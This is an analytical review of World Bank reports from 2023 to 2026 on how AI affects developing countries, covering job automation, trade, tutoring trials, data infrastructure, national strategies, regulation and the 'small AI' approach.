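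The argument that low wages discourage automation is weaker for generative AI, because a chatbot subscription at, say, US$20 a month costs far less than even a badly paid clerk. The low price could speed up both the benefits and the job losses. Gmyrek and colleagues expect the losses to come first in poor countries, because people in jobs that AI could automate usually have internet access already, while many of those it could help do not.

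Adoption has also spread faster than the chapter's argument suggests. According to the World Bank, more than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, though that is still less than their share of the world's population. This doesn't affect the chapter's argument about ownership, because using a foreign chatbot does not give a country any of the profits from it.

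The second route is trade. Many poor countries rely on exporting goods made with cheap labour. If machines in rich countries can make the same goods, demand for those exports falls, and so does their price. This worsens the exporter's terms of trade, the price of what it sells relative to the price of what it buys. If the price of shirts falls by 20 percent and the price of tractors stays the same, a country has to export 25 percent more shirts to buy each tractor. Investors also have less reason to build factories there, which pushes wages down further.

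Korinek and Stiglitz feared that this could reverse decades of progress in poor countries. The argument depends on the new machines replacing mainly unskilled workers and on poor countries being unable to move easily into other exports. When the Alonso model includes these conditions, the country with more unskilled labour can become permanently poorer.

Liu's team never reconciled this with the ILO estimates, in which AI could automate fewer than 1 percent of jobs in low-income countries. Both could be true, since automation abroad can put garment workers out of work even if no machine replaces anyone in their own factory. But that automation would involve robots, and generative AI more directly threatens exports of office services, such as call-centre work and programming. Liu's team noted that the services easiest to outsource may also be the easiest to automate. The rise in the Remote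 Labor Index makes that threat more serious than it looked in 2023.

The chapter describes both routes as risks and stresses how uncertain they are. A later Bank blog post, which eTrade for all republished, was less cautious and stated as fact that rich nations and big technology firms capture most of the gains, which no evidence in the chapter establishes.

### The hopeful case

The chapter also lists ways AI could help poor countries in areas such as farming, health care and tax collection. Its best-documented example is Togo, where the government sent emergency cash to poor people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Aiken and colleagues (2021) used machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone records to estimate who was poorest. According to the chapter, this cut exclusion errors, in which poor people wrongly miss out, by 4 to 21 percent.

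That comparison is with simpler options the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. Aiken and colleagues also compared their machine-learning method with a full register of households, which Togo did not have, and found that the method made 9 to 35 percent more exclusion errors. It was a good substitute for missing data in an emergency, but not a substitute for building a register. It was also not generative AI, so its success is weak evidence about chatbots.

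On education, the chapter cites an estimate that low- and middle-income countries need 58 million more teachers by 2030, and suggests that AI tutors could help if people oversee them. It had no results to cite, but trials have since produced encouraging ones. De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot based on GPT-4. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student past about 9 percent of their classmates.

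In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Google makes the tutor, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Teachers led the sessions in both countries, so the results support using AI to help teachers but not to fill in for the 58 million missing teachers. Students who were already doing well gained most in both trials, as the stronger business owners had in Kenya.

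## Did it show that developing countries were ready for AI, and what did it advise?

The report did not show that developing countries were ready for AI, because it did not measure readiness. Liu's team wrote that a lack of digital infrastructure, skills, adequate institutions and sound regulation slows AI adoption in these countries, but they set no standard for any of the four. They cited a news story about African countries' low ranking on an AI readiness index, but only for an African Union data policy, and they did not use the index.

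Readers therefore have to judge readiness from the rest of the report. Chapter 1 has useful figures on connectivity, covering broadband and internet use. The report has much less evidence on skills and institutions, since the AI chapter has no figures for how many people have digital skills or how well governments function.

### Exchange points and data centres

The report has better evidence on data infrastructure. An internet exchange point is where internet providers connect their networks directly. Without one, an email between customers of two providers in the same city may travel to another continent and back at the providers' expense. A data centre houses the computers that store and process data. The report counts "connected" data centres, which host equipment for many tenants and let them link their networks on site.

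In 2022, developing countries had less than half of the world's internet exchange points and a quarter of its connected data centres, according to the World Bank. High-income countries have about 17 percent of the world's people, so they had roughly 15 times as many connected data centres per person.

Among low- and lower-middle-income countries, data cost less than a fifth as much where an exchange point had attracted leading content companies as where there was no exchange point, and people used nearly three times as much mobile data. This probably overstates the effect of exchange points themselves, because content companies prefer large markets with decent networks, where data might be cheap anyway. The report's advice is still sensible. It recommends opening exchange points to competition, stopping dominant providers from discouraging their use, and pooling demand across a region so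 that small countries can attract data centres.

A shortage of data centres affects a country's readiness to build AI more than its readiness to use it. A student in Malawi who asks a chatbot a question needs a phone and a connection, and the computing usually happens on servers abroad. Local data centres matter more to a company training its own model, or to a government that cannot legally send health records overseas. The 2025 edition of the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report* makes this distinction clearer by presenting governments with a choice between building computing capacity at home and securing affordable access to it abroad.

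### National strategies

The AI chapter also cites governments' work on AI strategies as a sign of readiness. Egypt's 2021 strategy covers AI in government, AI for development, training and international cooperation, and favours using AI to assist workers rather than replace them. Brazil's strategy, from the same year, emphasises research, ethics and removing barriers to innovation. India planned trial projects in areas such as farming and health. Rwanda's cabinet approved a policy in April 2023 with six priorities, including skills, infrastructure and government use of AI.

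Liu's team described what these governments intended to do but gave no budget or result for any of them. Some of the evidence is even weaker, such as that for Kenya, which is a task force set up in 2018 to look at AI and distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies.

A published strategy shows that officials consider AI important and have agreed on some priorities, but not that they have the money or staff to carry them out. It may not even show that they could write one themselves, since Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, was leading the work in some countries.

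A government without a strategy may already be using AI. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* describes a survey of 60 economies, which found innovation at every income level, but much of the use was informal and limited to individual tasks. Persistent barriers included poor data, a lack of skills and weak oversight. Staff were also getting access to AI faster than governments were writing rules for it.

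The Bank still treats strategies as a sign of preparation. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), more than 80 countries had published one by the middle of 2026, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had. The Bank concluded that the countries with the most to gain "appear today to be the least prepared". That is probably true, but the same report has better evidence for it. For example, 32 percent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity in 2024, and 68 percent had no consistent internet access.

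### The playbook

The AI chapter ends with what Liu's team called "a new playbook for development", much of it drawn from Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 paper. The playbook starts from the idea that policies in rich countries encourage too much automation. Low interest rates make machines cheap to finance, limits on migration make workers scarce, and taxes often favour machines over labour.

Suppose a worker costs US$10,000 a year plus US$2,000 in payroll tax, and an untaxed machine that does the same job costs US$11,000. The employer saves US$1,000 by buying the machine, although the worker would be cheaper without the tax.

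Developing countries cannot change rich countries' policies. Liu's team advised them to steer adoption towards technologies that use labour, adapt these to local needs, and consider these aims when deciding which foreign investment to encourage. Steering adoption is easier with factory equipment than with generative AI. A sewing machine and a sewing robot are different purchases, but the same chatbot can help a clerk or replace one, depending on what the employer decides. The chapter does not explain how a government would influence that decision.

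Liu's team also suggested taxing some of the digital giants' monopoly profits. These are earnings beyond what a company needs to stay in business, and it can collect them because customers have few alternatives. In theory, the tax would do little economic harm because a company would keep selling the same product after paying it.

A tax on AI profits would be hard to collect because most of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in the United States or China. The chapter does not explain how a government such as Ghana's would tax their profits. This is a serious gap, because one of the chapter's main concerns is that a few countries will take the profits from AI at everyone else's expense.

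The proposal to tax big technology companies is also missing from the executive summary, which instead recommends using AI to make taxation more efficient.

Other taxes would be hard to raise too. The chapter recommends progressive taxation and less reliance on taxing labour, but it also cites estimates that the shadow economy, meaning business hidden from the authorities, equals 30 to 60 percent of national output in many developing countries. The chapter devotes only one sentence to support for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and doesn't say how that support would work or what it would cost.

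The last part of the playbook is growth through services. Liu's team thought countries could still pursue manufacturing but should pay more attention to services, including data labelling, in which people mark up images and other material for training AI. Labelling an hour of video from a self-driving car could take up to 800 hours. Even so, the chapter puts the whole labelling market at between US$1 billion and US$3 billion, less than 50 US cents for each person in the developing world.

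One problem with this advice, which Liu's team conceded, is that the services easiest to outsource may also be the easiest to automate. To send work abroad, a company usually has to break it into clear instructions and deliver it over the internet, and work in that form is also easy to give to an AI system. Data labelling is an example. In a disclosure statement in *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank listed several AI models that its researchers had used for "coding and labeling unstructured data". Labelling research data is different from labelling street scenes for a car, but it is similar enough to suggest that the labelling work proposed in 2023 may not last. Tourism, the chapter's other example, is harder to automate, though not every country can attract tourists.

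### The companies it consulted

The chapter supports its advice with a survey of industry leaders. The World Bank wrote that it surveyed "dozens" of them, but it thanked only 12 organisations: Alphabet, Atos Africa, Bureau Veritas, Business Finland, Meta, Microsoft, MEDEF International (a French business association), MTN, Orange, the Secure Identity Alliance, Sofrecom and Visa. Both numbers could be right if several people answered for each organisation.

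The Bank summarised the answers in a one-page box, without the questions or any counts. The box describes a "unanimous" emphasis on ethical deployment, but readers cannot tell how many people that covers or whether anyone disagreed about anything else. Few respondents were from developing countries, and MTN, a South African mobile operator, is the clearest exception.

According to the executive summary, industry leaders stressed the urgent need to invest in digital infrastructure and prepare workers for disruption. Some of them stand to gain from such investment, but they may well be right. The report's connectivity figures are better evidence for this than the survey, which adds very little.

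### Regulation

The chapter describes AI regulation in the European Union, the United States, Japan and China. The EU's proposed AI Act sorted systems by risk. A spam filter would face few requirements, a high-risk system in health care would have to meet strict ones before going on sale, and some uses would be banned. The United States relied on voluntary guidance, existing agencies and local laws, such as New York City's requirement for yearly bias assessments of AI used in hiring. Japan preferred non-binding guidelines. China combined guidelines with binding rules for particular technologies and made providers of generative AI responsible for what their systems produced.

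The chapter's outline of AI regulation was reasonable for 2023 but soon went out of date. The European Parliament approved the AI Act eight days after the report's release. The chapter also describes China's rules for generative AI as a draft, although the final version took effect in August 2023. Its reference for the White House's AI policy has the title and web address of a British government white paper.

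The forecast that Congress would pass the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 was wrong. The bill would have made companies assess the effects of automated systems used in important decisions, such as lending. After it lapsed, its sponsors introduced a new version in September 2023, which lapsed in January 2025.

The chapter does little to help a government with few regulators choose among these approaches. It warns that conflicting national rules can obstruct trade and that industries can gain too much influence over their regulators, but it doesn't recommend where to start. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* advises developing countries to start with voluntary industry standards for testing and independent audits, use existing laws against harms that markets do not prevent, and develop flexible AI rules over time.

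That is more practical for a small ministry than copying the AI Act. But voluntary standards depend on the goodwill of companies that a poor country has little influence over. The Bank acknowledges that market forces alone may not be enough.

### Bias, misinformation and existential risk

The AI chapter's short passages on privacy, bias, cybersecurity, misinformation and copyright are useful as a list of problems, but few of the examples come from developing countries. On privacy, the chapter cites a survey in which 96 percent of American companies with mainly remote or hybrid staff used software to monitor employees. On misinformation, it describes a fake video from 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his army to surrender.

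Liu's team misdescribed the best-known example of bias. They wrote that a health-care algorithm gave poor patients lower risk scores than equally ill wealthy ones, but the study they cited, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, compared Black and white patients in the United States. The algorithm used past spending on care as a stand-in for illness, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less. The same mistake could easily occur in a developing country, because people with poor access to clinics also have low medical spending.

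The chapter has one sentence on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Liu's team wrote that "some even warn" of a superintelligence that threatens humanity, and cited an opinion article in *Time* magazine that called for a pause in AI development. A stronger source would have been the May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and many leading researchers signed. The chapter does not discuss how such a disaster might happen or what governments could do to prevent it.

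In the foreword to *World Development Report 2026*, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, went further, advising poorer countries to leave that worry to "the rich world" and focus on using AI to improve people's lives.

This advice has some merit. A health ministry with a handful of technical staff has more urgent problems and almost no influence over how companies in California train their models. But a global catastrophe would also harm people in poor countries, and their governments have votes in international bodies that could set rules. The advice also does not suit China, a middle-income country with some of the world's leading AI companies.

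### What the 2025 edition added

The 2025 edition has far more data on AI than the 2023 edition. It still emphasises infrastructure and skills but organises its advice around the "four Cs": connectivity, compute (access to computing power), context (data in local languages and about local conditions) and competency. Context is the main addition. The four Cs don't include institutions and regulation, which Liu's team listed as barriers in 2023.

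The World Bank calls investment in the four Cs "largely no-regret", meaning it would be worthwhile however AI develops. That is convincing for internet access and basic skills, which are useful without AI, but less so for data centres, which are expensive, need reliable electricity and contain equipment that soon becomes outdated.

The edition reports that more than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries in mid-2025. The World Bank's fact sheet names Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam as the leading sources. The figure covers only middle-income countries, so it doesn't show how much the poorest countries use ChatGPT. It also isn't evidence of recent catching up, because middle-income countries already had half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch in November 2022, according to *World Development Report 2026*.

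The evidence on low-income countries is bleak. They have roughly 8 percent of the world's people but account for less than 1 percent of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). In the table, the ChatGPT figures come from *World Development Report 2026* and the data centre figures from the 2025 fact sheet.

| Income group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025 (%) | Share of world data centre capacity, June 2025 (%) |
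|---|---|---|
| High-income | nearly 25 | 77 |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8 | 18 |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7 | 5 |
| Low-income | 0.7 | less than 0.1 |

The ChatGPT column covers only people who are online. The fact sheet puts internet use at 27 percent in low-income countries and 93 percent in high-income ones. Multiplying the two sets of figures suggests that about one person in 500 in low-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with nearly one in four in high-income countries, where the share was roughly 120 times as high.

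Differences in internet access explain a factor of only about 3.4 in that ratio. The remaining factor of about 36 is a gap among people counted as internet users, so connectivity is a poor measure of readiness. Skills may explain part of the gap. According to the World Bank, fewer than 5 percent of people in low-income countries have basic digital skills, compared with 66 percent in high-income countries. Slow connections, expensive data and a shortage of tools in local languages probably matter too.

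ChatGPT use is also an imperfect measure of AI use. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, for example, so the upper-middle-income figure misses the many Chinese people who use other chatbots.

### Small AI

*World Development Report 2026* is not an independent check on the 2023 report, because Liu was on its core team and its director, Gaurav Nayyar, had reviewed the earlier report. The 2026 report is much more optimistic, however. In 2023, Liu's team asked whether AI would be a blessing or a curse for developing countries, while Gill wrote in 2026 that they have "more to gain—and less to fear" than rich ones. The World Bank still warned in its press release that AI could increase inequality between countries unless governments act.

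The 2026 volume advises countries to adopt existing tools and adapt them to local conditions, and the few that can afford it to eventually build advanced models. Liu's team had already recommended adapting foreign technology in 2023, but the later volume gives better reasons. In Nigeria, an AI tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Another tool, which screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, rejected more than 20 percent of nurses' photographs because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training images.

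The Bank mainly recommends spreading "small AI" widely. The term covers models small enough to run offline on a phone or laptop, tools built for one narrow task, and large models that people can reach from a basic phone by voice call or text message. The large models demand little of the user, but somebody still has to pay for them and the data centres that run them.

In 2023, Liu's team treated readiness for AI as something a country lacked and had to build. Small AI instead means choosing tools that work with what people already have. The World Bank still wants governments to invest in electricity, internet access and schools, but poor countries don't have to wait for all of that before they start using AI.

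Some results are promising. Rori, a tutoring system in Ghana, teaches mathematics by text message. Two half-hour sessions a week for eight months produced nearly a full year of extra learning and cost about US$5 per student.

Other examples are harder to judge. An Indian tool that listens to coughs correctly flagged nine in ten people when screening for tuberculosis, but the Bank does not say how often it flagged people without the disease. That rate matters because a tool could catch every case by flagging everyone. The Bank also found that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

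Gill's claim that AI is already spreading among businesses is based on a narrow survey. The survey found that one in five small firms in six developing economies uses a chatbot, a share only modestly below that in the United States. But it covered only formal businesses with at least five workers, and none of the six countries (India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand) is low-income.

The later volume keeps some of the 2023 playbook, with sections on social safety nets and on keeping AI markets competitive. Gill's recommendations in the foreword do not include a tax on monopoly profits, but they do include two ideas that were not in the 2023 playbook. He advises governments to make sure they can switch between suppliers without rebuilding their systems, and to favour predictive AI in back offices over generative AI in front-line services. Predictive AI estimates something from data,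 such as tomorrow's rainfall or which tax returns look suspicious.

A tutor that works by text message on a basic phone would be little use to most ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa, because 89 percent of them cannot read and understand a simple text. Voice calls could reach more of these children, provided that the model works in their language.
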